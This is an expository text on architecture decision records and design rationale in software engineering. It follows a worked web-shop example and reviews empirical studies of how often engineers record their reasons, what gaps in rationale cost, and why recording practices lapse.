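The web shop's record can use Nygard's five fields plus a section on the options considered. Developers at a Swedish company asked for the same section when Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues introduced them to the format (*Architecture Decision Records in Practice*, 2024).

> ADR 7: Sessions in the shop database
>
> Context: The shop looks up a customer's session each time they open a page. A lookup may take at most 5 milliseconds, and sessions must survive a restart of the web server. We measured lookups of 0.1 milliseconds in server memory, 4 in the existing database and 1 in a separate cache. The cache costs 60 dollars a month.
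>
> Decision: We will keep sessions in a table in the existing database.
>
> Considered options: We rejected server memory because a restart would empty it and log out every customer. We rejected the cache because the database is fast enough, and the cache would add a bill and a service to run.
>
> Status: Accepted.
>
> Consequences: We have nothing new to pay for or maintain. Each lookup takes 3 milliseconds longer than it would in the cache. Lookups are only 1 millisecond under the limit, so we must measure them again as traffic grows. Expired sessions will pile up until we decide how to delete them.

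A year later the shop has many more customers, and database lookups take 9 milliseconds, so the team writes a new record:

> ADR 12: Sessions in a separate cache
>
> Context: ADR 7 put sessions in the shop database, where a lookup took 4 milliseconds. With today's traffic it takes 9, and the limit is still 5. In a test with the same traffic, a lookup in a cache took 1 millisecond. Sessions must still survive a restart of the web server. The cache costs 60 dollars a month.
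>
> Decision: We will move sessions to a separate cache. This decision supersedes ADR 7.
>
> Considered options: We rejected a larger database server, which would bring lookups back to 4 milliseconds but cost 200 dollars a month. We rejected server memory for the reason given in ADR 7.
>
> Status: Accepted.
>
> Consequences: Lookups are within the limit again, and the database has less work to do. We have one more service to run and pay for. Restarting the cache could log customers out, so we will set it to save sessions to disk. Every customer will have to log in again on the day of the move.

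The team changes only the status line of ADR 7, to "Superseded by ADR 12". The measurement of 4 milliseconds stays, although it is no longer true, because it explains why the database was a sensible choice at the time. If the team had edited ADR 7 to describe the cache instead, a newcomer hoping to save 60 dollars a month might propose the database without learning that the shop had already outgrown it. Version control would still hold the earlier text, but the newcomer would have to know to look for it.

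Nygard observed that the consequences of one decision often become the context of the next. The narrow margin in ADR 7 became the problem in ADR 12, and the expired sessions also needed a decision. Suppose ADR 9 had set up a nightly job to delete them from the database. Once the sessions move to the cache, the job has nothing to delete, but neither ADR 7 nor ADR 12 mentions it. McCall's PHI notation would have linked the question of where to store sessions to the question of how to delete expired ones, but ADR authors have to add such references themselves.

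Architecture decision records (ADRs) often do not mention the earlier decisions they depend on. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, call an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing the first would force a review of the second. For example, in a publishing system built for the British government website GOV.UK, ADR 9 stores every revision of a document in the application's own database. This depends on the choice of a local data store in ADR 2, but ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2. Two language models looked for the premises of 60 records. They agreed on 61 premises, and for 58 of these they also agreed on whether the later record referred to the premise. In 16 of those 58 cases, the later record did not refer to it. A human annotator checked 32 of the premises for such references and agreed with the models on 30.

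Few of these gaps had caused visible trouble. The researchers found only two or three records that a team still listed as accepted although they depended on a superseded decision. They checked only 30 of the 66 replacements for unlinked cases, so there may be more.

### Who keeps decision records

Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) studied public GitHub repositories in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), Buchgeher's team searched for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had "arch", "adr", "design" or "decision" in their path, then removed false matches by hand. This left 921 repositories with at least one record.

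That is a tiny share of the many millions of repositories on GitHub. Buchgeher and colleagues conclude that adoption is low, although the number of repositories with records was rising every year. The search would have missed records in wikis, other file formats and private repositories, so the true number is higher. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) notes that Buchgeher and colleagues doubted whether their results would apply to companies' closed-source software. Zimmermann, who helped create several of the templates and tools, believes that recording decisions has been mainstream in industry since about 2010, but gives no figures.

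About half of the 921 repositories contained only one to five records. Buchgeher and colleagues take this as a sign that teams had tried the idea without definitively adopting it. Some of the projects, though, may have been so small that five records covered every significant decision. Of the 882 repositories that Su and colleagues could still download, half had about 5,200 lines of code or fewer, and a quarter had about 700 or fewer. In the repositories with more systematic use, two or more people wrote records over a longer period. Most repositories used Nygard's template, which has no standard place for rejected options.

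In *Architecture Decision Records*, Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) returned to the same 921 repositories and counted 5,800 records, an average of about six each. Roughly 63% of them had the status "accepted" or an equivalent from the start. The researchers conclude that these records bypassed the deliberation that ADRs are meant to capture. That may be too harsh, because a team can discuss a draft in a meeting or a code review and add the file only once everyone agrees. Still, a record that enters the repository as "accepted" doesn't show later readers when its author wrote the reasons or whether anyone questioned them.

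The same study compared the use of records with measures of project quality, such as signs of poor design in the code and the time developers took to resolve reported issues. The correlations were mostly small. Even strong ones would have been hard to interpret, since a careful team might both write records and produce better code.

Records do not always stay in their original location. Su and colleagues selected 132 of the larger and more active projects, which had contained 1,235 records in a recognisable template. Only 980 were still in their original location, and 23 projects had none left there. A missing file may have moved to another folder, but links to its old location no longer work.

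The more committed projects do seem to follow the rule on superseding. Sandulu and colleagues examined repositories from Buchgeher's list that kept numbered records in a dedicated directory. In October 2026, 36 of these held 1,060 records, about 29 each. Teams in 29 of the 36 had superseded at least one record, and the total was 66 records, or 6%. The researchers' program could not recognise a status for another 283. The share of decisions that had changed may be higher than 6%, because a team can reverse a decision in the code without writing a new record.

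Evidence from inside companies is scarcer. Joe Runde and Michael Keeling adopted ADRs at IBM on the team that built the Watson Discovery Service. In their experience report for the Agile Alliance, they recall doing so after Runde had spent two months tracking down requirements and asking colleagues what the team could build.

Ahmeti and colleagues followed two teams at a Swedish engineering and consulting company for three months. The teams maintained a system that the company's 19,000 employees used. Before the study, five of six respondents said that the teams documented architectural decisions rarely or occasionally. The researchers then ran a workshop and drew up seven guidelines with the teams. These included having another developer review each record and discussing new records at a fortnightly developer meeting.

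Average satisfaction with how architectural decisions were documented rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a four-point agreement scale. Seven of the nine people in the second survey said they had used the shared records. One developer liked no longer having to remember the decisions. An architect found the records easy to write and said the hardest part might be deciding whether a change needed a record or was just normal maintenance.

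The teams still had trouble with decisions that affected several parts of the system. Developers wanted to keep each record next to the code it concerned, but another team might depend on the same decision and never look there. The participants suggested standard tags that would let people search across all repositories.

Very few people answered the two surveys, and the number differed between them. The researchers introduced the practice themselves and spent four weeks at the company, which probably made the teams more diligent. Their results show that developers can adopt decision records quickly when someone helps them start. Three months was too short to find out whether the records reduced the time experienced developers spent explaining the system to newcomers, or whether the teams would keep writing them after the researchers left.

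## How often are reasons missing, and what does that cost?

A project without architecture decision records (ADRs) may still record its reasons in design specifications, bug reports or commit messages. Counts of ADRs on GitHub are therefore a poor guide to how much rationale engineers record overall, and most of the evidence on that comes from asking engineers.

### What architects and developers say they record

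For *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (2008), Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues questioned software designers and architects with at least three years' experience. They invited 171 of their industry contacts and postgraduate students, who forwarded the invitation to 376 more people. Of the 127 replies, 81 were complete and came from people with enough experience. These 81 had worked in information technology for an average of 17 years, and nearly all lived in Australasia or Asia.

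Of these respondents, 63% said that they documented their design rationale completely. Their answers about particular kinds of information were less encouraging. The table gives the share who chose 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always):

| Kind of information | Use it when deciding | Document it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits of the design | 85% | 69% |
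| Complexity | 70% | 51% |
| Tradeoffs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design will work | 85% | 47% |
| Cost | 69% | 46% |
| Certainty that the team can build it | 77% | 40% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 56% | 36% |

Respondents used every kind of information except assumptions more often than they wrote it down. Only 43% often or always documented the decisions they had discarded, and 36% seldom or never did. Tang and colleagues suspect that designers prefer to pass on good news. This would explain why benefits rank so far above weaknesses, but it may not explain the low figures for certainty, since few people would think to write in a specification how confident they felt. In the web shop, the most useful sentence in ADR 7 a year later was that lookups were only 1 millisecond under the limit, a weakness many of these architects would have left out.

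When asked why rationale went unrecorded, 60% of respondents cited a lack of time or budget, 42% a lack of standards and 30% a lack of suitable tools, while only 10% said recording it was not useful. The twenty respondents who described how they documented their reasons mentioned office software, company templates and general design tools, but no tool like gIBIS.

Engineers probably record their reasons less often than these figures suggest. People who care about rationale were more likely to answer a survey about it, and nobody inspected the documents. Tang and colleagues point out that their results do not show whether another designer could understand an architecture from its documentation without further help. The survey is also old. The researchers had the results by 2005, six years before Nygard proposed ADRs.

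For smaller decisions, the usual place for a reason is the commit message. Tian and colleagues (*What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, 2022) looked for an accepted standard in 46 earlier studies and in advice developers had published online, then surveyed developers. About 93% agreed that a message should summarise what changed and say why the change was necessary.

*Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) describes commit messages in open-source projects as inconsistent and often incomplete. However, a reason missing from a message may be recorded elsewhere. The same paper reports that Li and colleagues reworked Tian's data to take account of each commit's issue report or pull request (a proposal to merge a change). For example, "Move sessions to cache, see issue 212" gives no reason, but issue 212 may describe in detail the slow lookups that prompted the change.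 A reader then has to follow the link, and the reason is available only as long as the team keeps its old issues.

*Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, 2022), a more recent survey, had results much like Tang's. It extended the earlier study that split the rationale of a commit into 15 components. Of fewer than 50 participants, 71% said they recorded the rationale of their commits often or almost always. Yet, as the earlier study showed, the same people seldom recorded the alternatives or the constraints. Perhaps developers who say they record the rationale are thinking mainly of the purpose of the change, which takes one line to write.

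Some teams include headings for the reasons behind a change in the form developers fill in when they open a pull request. Developers can leave these headings blank. In *Toward Better Understanding and Documentation of Rationale for Code Changes*, Al Safwan (2023) trained statistical models that predicted with high accuracy which ones developers would leave blank, so the gaps follow a pattern.

### What readers cannot find

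Watching developers at work avoids some of the problems of self-reports. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) sat with 17 developers at Microsoft for about 90 minutes each, taking notes while the developers worked and thought aloud. They sorted what the developers were looking for into 21 types of information. Four of these concerned design:

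- what a piece of code is for
- what the program is supposed to do
- why someone implemented the code in this way
- what a change would affect

Ko and colleagues found that questions about design were the hardest for developers to answer. Why code was written a particular way was among the questions they most often had to postpone. Often the only person who knew the answer was unavailable, and the developer had to put off the whole task.

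Developers also lacked information other than rationale. Venolia (2010), in *The Next IDE*, charted how the searches ended. Developers usually found out what their coworkers had been doing, but they deferred many searches for the code that had caused a program's current state. A record of reasons would not have given them the answer, because they were trying to understand the program's behaviour.

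Two-thirds of the Microsoft developers in LaToza's surveys called understanding rationale a serious problem. The developers surveyed relied mainly on the code itself. Of the time they spent understanding code, an average of 42% went to reading it, 20% to using a debugger, and 16% to looking at check-in comments and version differences. If the code did not give them the answer, they usually asked a teammate. Only 17% had serious trouble understanding code they had written themselves some time ago, against 56% for other people's code, which suggests that authors remember a good deal that they never write down.

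LaToza and colleagues describe a developer who traced an error back through several objects to code that belonged to a colleague. He went to the colleague's office to ask about the reasons behind the code, made a change based on the answer, found that it would not work, and went back to ask again. Such visits take up two people's time, and 62% of developers said that having to switch tasks because of requests from teammates or managers was a serious problem. The developer who gets an answer very rarely writes it down, so the next person with the same question has to interrupt someone again.

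It is less clear how much of the problem came from the documents themselves. In interviews, developers said they wrote design documents to organise their thoughts and get through a review, then hardly ever read or updated them. But the developers who answered the follow-up survey said their teams had written an average of 7.6 documents about internal matters in the past year and kept 51% of them up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts, but both may be true if developers could not tell which documents were out of date and so had to check the code anyway.

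Al Safwan and Servant's participants estimated how long they spent searching for the rationale of a commit. When it was easy to find, 55% usually spent less than 10 minutes. In hard cases, 68% spent more than 20 minutes and 46% more than 30. One said the time depended on how quickly the person they asked responded. More than half needed rationale at least several times a week. Without it, 7% could not complete their work and another 30% would struggle to, though 46% said they could manage despite needing it. Only 11% said they rarely or almost never found it.

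Developers also forget their own reasons. About 12% of the searches participants described concerned their own code, and one developer had looked for the reasons of a person "who also happened to be me".

The two Microsoft studies are not fully independent, since DeLine and Venolia worked on both. Both also describe teams who sat close together and could easily ask each other in person, which probably made written reasons less necessary. A developer who adopts an open-source library may have nobody to ask. In Al Safwan and colleagues' study, 24% of the searches concerned code from outside the developer's own team.

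### Whether a record leads to better decisions

The time developers spend searching for a reason is the easiest loss to measure, but a developer who does not find the reason may also make a bad decision. Few researchers have tested whether this happens. *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* (2008) observes that many, if not most, rationale projects received little or no empirical evaluation, and that it remained uncertain whether the benefits would justify the cost.

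*Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?* (Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell, 2000) reports an early controlled experiment in which participants predicted the effects of changes to a software architecture. Those with access to the design rationale worked faster and made better predictions, according to *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006). But only some of the improvement was statistically significant, so chance could explain the rest, and Bratthall's team asked for further studies.

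Falessi, Cantone and Becker followed up with an experiment. They gave 50 master's students in Rome the design of an invented hospital management system. The requirements had changed, the original designers had left, and the students had to remake decisions such as how users should log in. Each student received two old decisions, one with only its outcome and the other with its rationale as well. The rationale resembled the weighted QOC table for the web shop, but with scores for how far each alternative fulfilled each goal instead of pluses and minuses.

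The students first worked alone and then met in teams of five to agree on the decisions together. The researchers discarded the data of eight students and one team, who had rounded off all their times. The remaining data gave these results:

| | With rationale | Without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
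| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Rationale helped the students choose correctly more often, and this effect was statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. On one of the ten decisions, no student chose correctly without the rationale.

The result for teams is less dramatic than it looks. A team's decision combined five separate ones, and it apparently counted as correct only if all five were. If five people each independently have a 64% chance of being right, all five will be right only 11% of the time. The teams without rationale were also right 11% of the time, so their discussions seem to have added nothing. At 86% each, the figure would be 47%, and the teams with rationale did better than that. But only nine teams remained, and the percentages correspond to six correct teams against one, so a couple of different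 outcomes would have changed them a great deal.

A larger problem is the definition of a correct decision. Falessi and colleagues considered two definitions, the alternative that most participants chose and the most useful one, and judged that these coincided in every case. However, the students who had the rationale had also received scores favouring a particular alternative, and their choices helped determine which was most popular. The experiment may partly have measured whether students could follow a scoring system they had just been trained to use for 11 hours.

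The comparison was also unusually favourable to documentation. The researchers wrote a complete rationale and handed it to students, and the students who didn't get it couldn't ask the original designers. But developers in the Microsoft teams could usually ask someone when there was no record, and they might not find or trust a record that did exist.

Most of the students had some experience in software companies, but few were professionals. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Experienced maintainers can often guess why a colleague chose a database, so they need a record less, but they are also better at noticing when recorded reasons no longer apply. The findings probably apply best to newcomers to a team, whom the students most resembled. Experienced people are hard to recruit in large numbers. For example, the controlled experiment in *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*,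 which tested a method for capturing rationale during design, had 10 experienced architects.

### When a record does not answer the question

Even when a design record exists, it may not contain the reason a reader is looking for. In 1996, Laurent Karsenty gave designers documents that described an earlier design and the reasons for it, and counted how many of their questions the documents answered. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) reports that the documents answered 41% of the questions, which included questions about the reasons for decisions and the other possible choices. Later accounts disagree about what the designers were working on. The 1997 paper describes a mechanical engineering problem, whereas Falessi, Cantone and Becker describe the maintenance of a nine-month-old software project.

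The other 59% of the questions went unanswered although a record existed. In ADR 7, the web shop's team recorded that a lookup may take at most 5 milliseconds, but not who set that limit or whether customers would notice 9. A developer who wants to avoid paying for a cache needs that information. A team that keeps no records can start writing them, but this team would have had to anticipate a question that nobody was asking when it wrote ADR 7.

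Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, tried to find out which questions readers are likely to have. They gave 50 master's students documented decisions for a public transport system, with 13 kinds of information taken from Tyree and Akerman's template. Each student used the documents for five tasks:

- checking whether the designer had misjudged the possible solutions
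- checking whether the designer had misunderstood the requirements
- verifying the design
- finding conflicts between new requirements and old decisions
- judging the effects of a change

After each task, the students rated each kind of information as useless, optional or required. On average, 91% called the description of the problem required, 79% the decision, 74% the related requirements, 72% the alternatives and 67% the arguments. Fewer called the constraints (54%), the assumptions (49%) or the implications of the decision (21%) required.

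The students' need for some items depended on the task. They needed to know whether a decision was still in force more when judging the effects of a change than when spotting a misunderstood requirement. They needed the arguments more than the requirements when checking whether a designer knew the possible solutions. Their need for alternatives and arguments did not differ significantly between tasks.

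Comparing these ratings with Tang's survey suggests that engineers record the wrong things. Tang's architects most often documented constraints and assumptions, which only about half the students required. Many more students required alternatives, but fewer than half the architects regularly documented the options they had discarded. The comparison is rough because it compares Italian students with experienced architects in Australasia and Asia, using two different scales. Still, it fits what Al Safwan's participants reported, that alternatives were among the hardest components to find.

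Falessi and colleagues proposed that teams record only what the expected tasks require. If every item takes equally long to write, leaving out those that fewer than half of readers require would save about half the effort. But this rule could discard the assumptions, which seems like a mistake, because the students reported how often they felt they needed an item, not how much harm its absence would do. A reader of the Ariane 5 software might have felt no need for the assumption about the rocket's flight path until the launch failed. The researchers also didn't remove items from the documents to see whether the students' answers got worse.

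Falessi and colleagues also suggested a way to decide whether documentation is worth writing for a given task. A team multiplies the probability that the task will come up by the benefit of having the record, then divides by the effort of writing and maintaining it. We can make a rough estimate for a record like ADR 7 from the evidence above. The students in the hospital experiment took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision from scratch, and 3 minutes to update it when the requirements changed. Suppose that a developer without a record spends 30 minutes looking for a reason, and that the record answers 41% of such questions immediately. The record then saves an average of about 12 minutes per question, so after two questions it has saved more time than it took to write.

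That calculation combines figures from three unrelated studies and counts only the searcher's time. It leaves out the time of the colleague who has to stop work to answer, and the damage done when a maintainer gives up looking and makes a bad change.

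## Why do engineers stop recording their reasons?

If a record like ADR 7 makes up for the effort of writing it after two questions, teams have good reason to keep writing them. Yet about half of the GitHub repositories with decision records contained five or fewer. In *Design Rationale: The Rationale and the Barriers*, Horner and Atwood (2006) asked why so many more papers describe rationale systems than describe successes with them. Researchers have offered at least five explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about which reasons engineers will leave out and when they will stop keeping records.

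### The writer pays and someone else benefits

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) studied software for groups, such as shared calendars and project management systems. One example is a program that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free time. It saves some effort for the person who calls the meeting, usually a manager, but everyone else has to keep an electronic calendar. In practice, few people without a secretary kept one, so the program would treat them as free all day and book meetings that clashed with their other work. Grudin concluded that such software fails when it requires extra work from people who see no direct benefit. Managers approve it anyway because they judge it by what it would do for them.

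MIT CSAIL points out that designers already know how their design works and why, so a written explanation benefits the people who come later. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, doubt that any designer will write good rationale purely for an unknown person who might need it at some unknown time for an unknown task.

A record like ADR 7 takes about 17 minutes to write and saves an average of 12 minutes per question. But only about 12% of the searches that Al Safwan and Servant's participants described concerned the developer's own code. At that rate the author saves about a minute and a half per question and needs 12 questions to recover the 17 minutes, whereas the team needs two. This overstates the author's loss if colleagues would otherwise have asked the author in person. An author who is about to change jobs gets none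 of that time back.

If Grudin is right, we would expect engineers to record their reasons while doing so helps them and stop soon afterwards. The Microsoft developers LaToza and colleagues interviewed did roughly that, neglecting their design documents once a review was over. The most common reason given in the Tang survey for not recording decisions, a lack of time or budget, also fits Grudin's explanation, but it would fit almost any other, because people who are short of time drop whatever they value least.

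Effort is only one of the things that discourage engineers from recording their reasons. According to MIT CSAIL, designers are often delighted to describe the interesting parts of a design to each other, but nobody has found a way to make describing them to software as enjoyable. Engineers writing for an absent reader also have to guess what needs explaining, without a colleague's questions to guide them.

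Companies can order people to do the extra work. Grudin thought this would often fail for small applications, because an organisation will rearrange jobs around an expensive new computer system but not around every program it buys. Code documentation was an encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, programmers who were used to leaving their code undocumented might have resented an order to document it, but by 1988 the task was in their job descriptions and new recruits accepted it. Yet Microsoft developers in the 2000s still struggled to find out why code was written as it was, so requiring programmers to document their code evidently does not guarantee that they record their reasons.

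Grudin preferred to make sure everyone who does the work benefits from it directly. Buckingham Shum and colleagues adopted this as a principle for their own tools, "value now, value later".

### Notations demand structure too early

Another explanation is that a formal notation forces people to draw distinctions they cannot yet make. It is best known by the title of Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall's paper, *Formality Considered Harmful*. If formality is the main obstacle, we would expect engineers who happily explain a decision in conversation to give up when a tool asks them to sort the explanation into labelled parts.

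Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe a study that used video to analyse software designers as they learned to use QOC on paper. The designers had to switch between four mental tasks:

- unbundling: separating ideas that someone has expressed together
- classification: deciding whether each idea is a question, an option or a criterion
- naming: giving it a short but meaningful label
- structuring: linking it to the ideas already on the page

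Suppose a developer at the web shop says, "The cache is quicker, but I'm the one who'll have to get up at night when it breaks." The developer is assessing one option against two criteria. The note-taker has to separate them, decide whether the second is "low running costs" or something new, such as "no night work", and then work out how well the database meets it, all while the discussion moves on.

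Designers also don't always compare options. In a second study of QOC, Buckingham Shum (1995) found that laying out separate, competing options did not suit designers who were developing a single complex option in depth. For example, a developer might start with a database table for sessions, find that lookups are slow, add an index, and then change how sessions expire. The developer never has two designs to compare, and would have to invent alternatives to each step to fill in a QOC diagram.

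Buckingham Shum and colleagues recall that researchers in the late 1980s expected their tools to let designers record their deliberations as they worked, using networks of icons so intuitive that nobody would need to learn a cryptic notation. Reports of "cognitive overhead", the extra mental effort of using the tools, began to appear soon after people tried them. A 1994 survey found surprisingly weak evidence that the tools were usable or useful, given how much work had gone into building them. Many researchers moved on. Gutierrez Lopez (2018) reported that rationale tools had still not been widely adopted, because they tend to constrain designers' thinking.

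Buckingham Shum and colleagues argue that some of this effort is useful, because people understand a problem more deeply when they work out how its parts relate. A tool that removed the effort might remove that benefit too. Filling in the web shop's QOC table, for example, made the team ask whether sessions in the cache would survive a restart. If the sorting is worth keeping, a team has to decide who should do it. The Compendium tool gives most of it to a trained facilitator and offers beginners templates with ready-made questions for familiar kinds of problem.

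Another remedy is to postpone the sorting. In *Effective Design Rationale*, a book chapter also published in 2006, Horner and Atwood recommend incremental formalisation, a method that Shipman developed with Raymond McCall. Designers write freely while they work, and gradually translate their notes into a notation later. This avoids premature distinctions, but somebody has to do the translation when the decision no longer interests them.

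The trouble with notations cannot fully explain why engineers don't record their reasons, because they also leave reasons out of ordinary prose. Few GitHub projects have architecture decision records, even though these need no special notation. The critique of formality therefore explains the failure of IBIS and QOC tools better than it explains the general shortage of recorded reasons.

### Recording interrupts the work, and some reasons are hard to state

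Designers rarely have a convenient moment to write down their reasons. Horner and Atwood draw on the design theorist Donald Schön, who observed that designers reflect most on their work when something unexpected happens. During routine work they may see nothing worth recording, and when something goes wrong they need all their attention for the problem. By the time it is over, they may have left the project or forgotten what they considered.

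Stopping to write can also harm the product. Horner and Atwood cite a later paper, from 1996, in which Grudin warned that exploring and recording many alternatives can take people away from critical work and make a team miss its opportunity. For example, a start-up that spends a month documenting why it chose a database may lose its customers to a faster competitor.

Some reasons are tacit: people act on them without being able to bring them to mind. An experienced developer, for example, may distrust a design without knowing why. Incentives and simpler notation will not get such reasons recorded. Discussion with colleagues can uncover some of them, but Horner and Atwood note that this takes time and tends to uncover only what matters to the problem at hand, which may not be what a later reader wants to know.

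A record may also lack an alternative because no one thought of it. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people cannot examine every possibility, so they settle for one that is good enough. Readers of ADR 7 cannot tell whether the team considered storing sessions in the customer's browser and forgot to record it, or never considered it.

People can evidently put much of the missing rationale into words when somebody asks, so most of it isn't tacit. Developers at Microsoft regularly asked their teammates, and only 11% of the developers in Al Safwan and Servant's survey said that they rarely or almost never found the rationale they needed. The answers aren't always complete or accurate, though, and one developer in LaToza's study had to ask a colleague twice.

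A company could avoid interrupting anyone by filming every design meeting. Buckingham Shum and colleagues reject this option because hours of video would be of little use as an archive unless someone indexed them. Filming meetings would also miss decisions that people make in corridors, by telephone or alone at their desks.

### Candid reasons can be used against their author

Engineers leave out some reasons on purpose. Horner and Atwood suggest that designers may hesitate to record decisions that people with more information could criticise later. People who have worked around an official procedure may not want to document the workaround. Organisations may want to keep their reasons from competitors or political opponents, and individuals may be reluctant to share their knowledge without knowing who will use it or how.

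ADR 7 contains the sentence "Lookups are only 1 millisecond under the limit". If the shop becomes slow and loses sales, a colleague could read this as a sensible warning, but an angry manager or a customer's lawyer could cite it as proof that the team knew the risk and went ahead. Leaving the sentence out would have protected the shop from that accusation, but a maintainer would have lost the most useful part of the record.

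If engineers fear blame, we would expect them to leave out doubts, weaknesses and shortcuts more often than benefits, even though benefits take just as long to write down. In the Tang survey, about twice as many architects regularly documented a design's benefits as its weaknesses, which matches this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because architects often write documents to win approval for a design, and people who want approval tend to dwell on the advantages whether or not they fear blame.

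Grudin gives a more direct example, which he heard from a colleague. One company's work management system let employees report priority problems, but anyone who did so began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would go to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting priority problems. The system then alerted its administrator that they were no longer using it, and complaints followed. In response, the employees wrote programs that occasionally opened files and changed the dates, so that the system would register activity. The company eventually withdrew the system.

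This anecdote is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether fear or inconvenience was the cause, because a report to the chief executive means extra work as well as extra exposure. It does show that when a company makes records compulsory without making them safe or useful, employees can satisfy an automatic check with records that contain nothing.

Sometimes people don't state their reasons in the discussion being recorded. Grudin expected people to resist group decision systems that stored information they would rather keep within the meeting. Horner and Atwood add that people may express disagreement by staying silent to avoid a confrontation, in which case an IBIS map of the meeting would show no objection.

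Horner and Atwood propose letting designers choose which reasons to share widely. This would probably make designers franker with their immediate colleagues, but it would also keep the frankest reasons from the outsiders and later maintainers who have nobody to ask.

### Records go stale, and readers cannot find them

A team may write good records and then stop because nobody uses them. Horner and Atwood describe a vicious circle in which readers ignore a rationale system because they find it too much trouble to search, and designers then see no point in adding to it.

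Part of the difficulty is that writers cannot foresee what readers will need. Horner and Atwood cite the information retrieval researcher Nicholas Belkin, who argued that information becomes relevant only to someone with a particular gap in their knowledge. Readers may not be able to describe that gap well enough to search for what would fill it. Horner and Atwood's conference paper also cites the researcher Alison Kidd's finding that knowledge workers depend very little on filed information, because they cannot reliably predict when or how they will use it.

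Asking a colleague is often easier than consulting a written record. Eureka's *Colouring the path to design success*, a magazine report about engineering design, reports that engineers prefer to ask each other because it is faster, the colleague knows the context and remembers the answer, the question can change as they talk, and they trust the person. A written record lacks most of these advantages. A reader of ADR 7 cannot ask it a follow-up question and needs to check that the lookup times are still accurate.

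Records do decay, as the outdated documents at Microsoft and the missing files in Su and colleagues' sample showed. Decay can explain why teams give up after they have started, but it does little to explain why many projects never wrote a record. It is also not obviously why others stopped after five, because a team that writes five records in its first month has had almost no chance to find out whether they will help a maintainer two years later.

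That delay may itself discourage people. Horner and Atwood point out that a rationale system can confirm that it has stored a designer's reasons, but not that they are useful. A programmer can check a bug fix by running the program, but one who writes a good ADR gets no comparable sign of success and may have left the company before anybody reads it.

The remedies for staleness and for difficult notations conflict. Free text is easy to write but hard to search in a structured way. Sorting reasons into labelled parts makes them easier to find, but it requires the same work that made designers abandon IBIS and QOC.

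### Cases in which recording lasted

*Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (1990), by K. C. Burgess Yakemovic and Jeff Conklin, describes an early industrial trial in which a software team at the computer company NCR used IBIS. In 2005, Buckingham Shum and colleagues wrote that the "limited success" of gIBIS in an industrial case study had persuaded them that its problems could be overcome. Their judgment was hardly independent, since the colleagues included Conklin, who had helped create gIBIS.

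The commercial successor, QuestMap, had a few isolated cases of extended use before it disappeared from the market. Its developers concluded that IBIS could be useful in design meetings if people had learned the mental skills it requires. Some of those people might then want software to help them. This fits Grudin's argument, since participants in a meeting benefit at once from a clearer discussion. It also supports the critics of formality, because people benefited only after learning a difficult skill.

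The aircraft engine maker Rolls-Royce used a rationale tool on a much larger scale. Researchers at Cambridge University developed this tool, the Design Rationale editor (DRed), in close collaboration with the company. *Capturing design rationale* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2009) describes DRed as a simple and unobtrusive tool, based on IBIS, in which engineers map their reasons as a graph as they design.

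Engineers were more willing to use DRed than is usual for a tool of this kind. Wallace, Bracewell and Ahmed (2004) reported in *DRed and Design Folders* that practising designers "appear surprisingly willing to use it". In the same year, Rolls-Royce's director of research and technology gave its developers an award for creativity, and Cambridge University Engineering Department wrote that the company was rapidly adopting the tool. Eureka later reported that 600 engineering designers had received it, at sites in Derby, Bristol, Dahlewitz and Montreal. Each took a two-and-a-half-hour course.

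Engineers who recorded their reasons in DRed benefited almost immediately. *A Tool for Capturing Design Rationale* (Bracewell and Wallace, 2003) describes its graphs as highly suitable for review meetings and design reports. Engineers can therefore use the rationale to present a design to reviewers, so recording it is not an additional task. DRed also displays the status of each element and how complete the design is, so engineers can see which issues still need an answer.

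Bracewell, Gourtovaia and colleagues (2007), in *Extending design rationale to capture an integrated design information space*, report that engineers used the tool mainly in the early stages of design and for finding the root cause of problems in products already in service and designing solutions to them. In both, an engineer has to keep track of several possible answers at once, so a map of options and arguments is useful even before anyone else reads it.

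According to Eureka, Rolls-Royce made DRed mandatory for all design reviews, so the number of people who used it does not show how many would have chosen to. The comment about surprisingly willing designers suggests that compulsion was not the only reason they used it. But that comment came from DRed's developers, and Bracewell and Wallace also wrote a 2006 evaluation of the tool with a third author, *Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes*.

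Rolls-Royce was still interested ten years after the first paper. Gareth Armstrong of Rolls-Royce co-wrote *Supporting Communication in the Supply Chain with Design Rationale Maps* (2013), which considers how companies working on the same project can use such maps to communicate.

DRed is strong evidence that engineers will sometimes use a formal notation. It required the same basic distinctions as gIBIS, and the training took less than a day. The best explanation for the different outcome is that the engineers needed the graph themselves, for an investigation or for a review they had to attend anyway. The review requirement would have strengthened this incentive and also gave every record at least one reader soon after it was written. Rolls-Royce may also have been a favourable setting, because aircraft engines stay in service for decades and mistakes are expensive.

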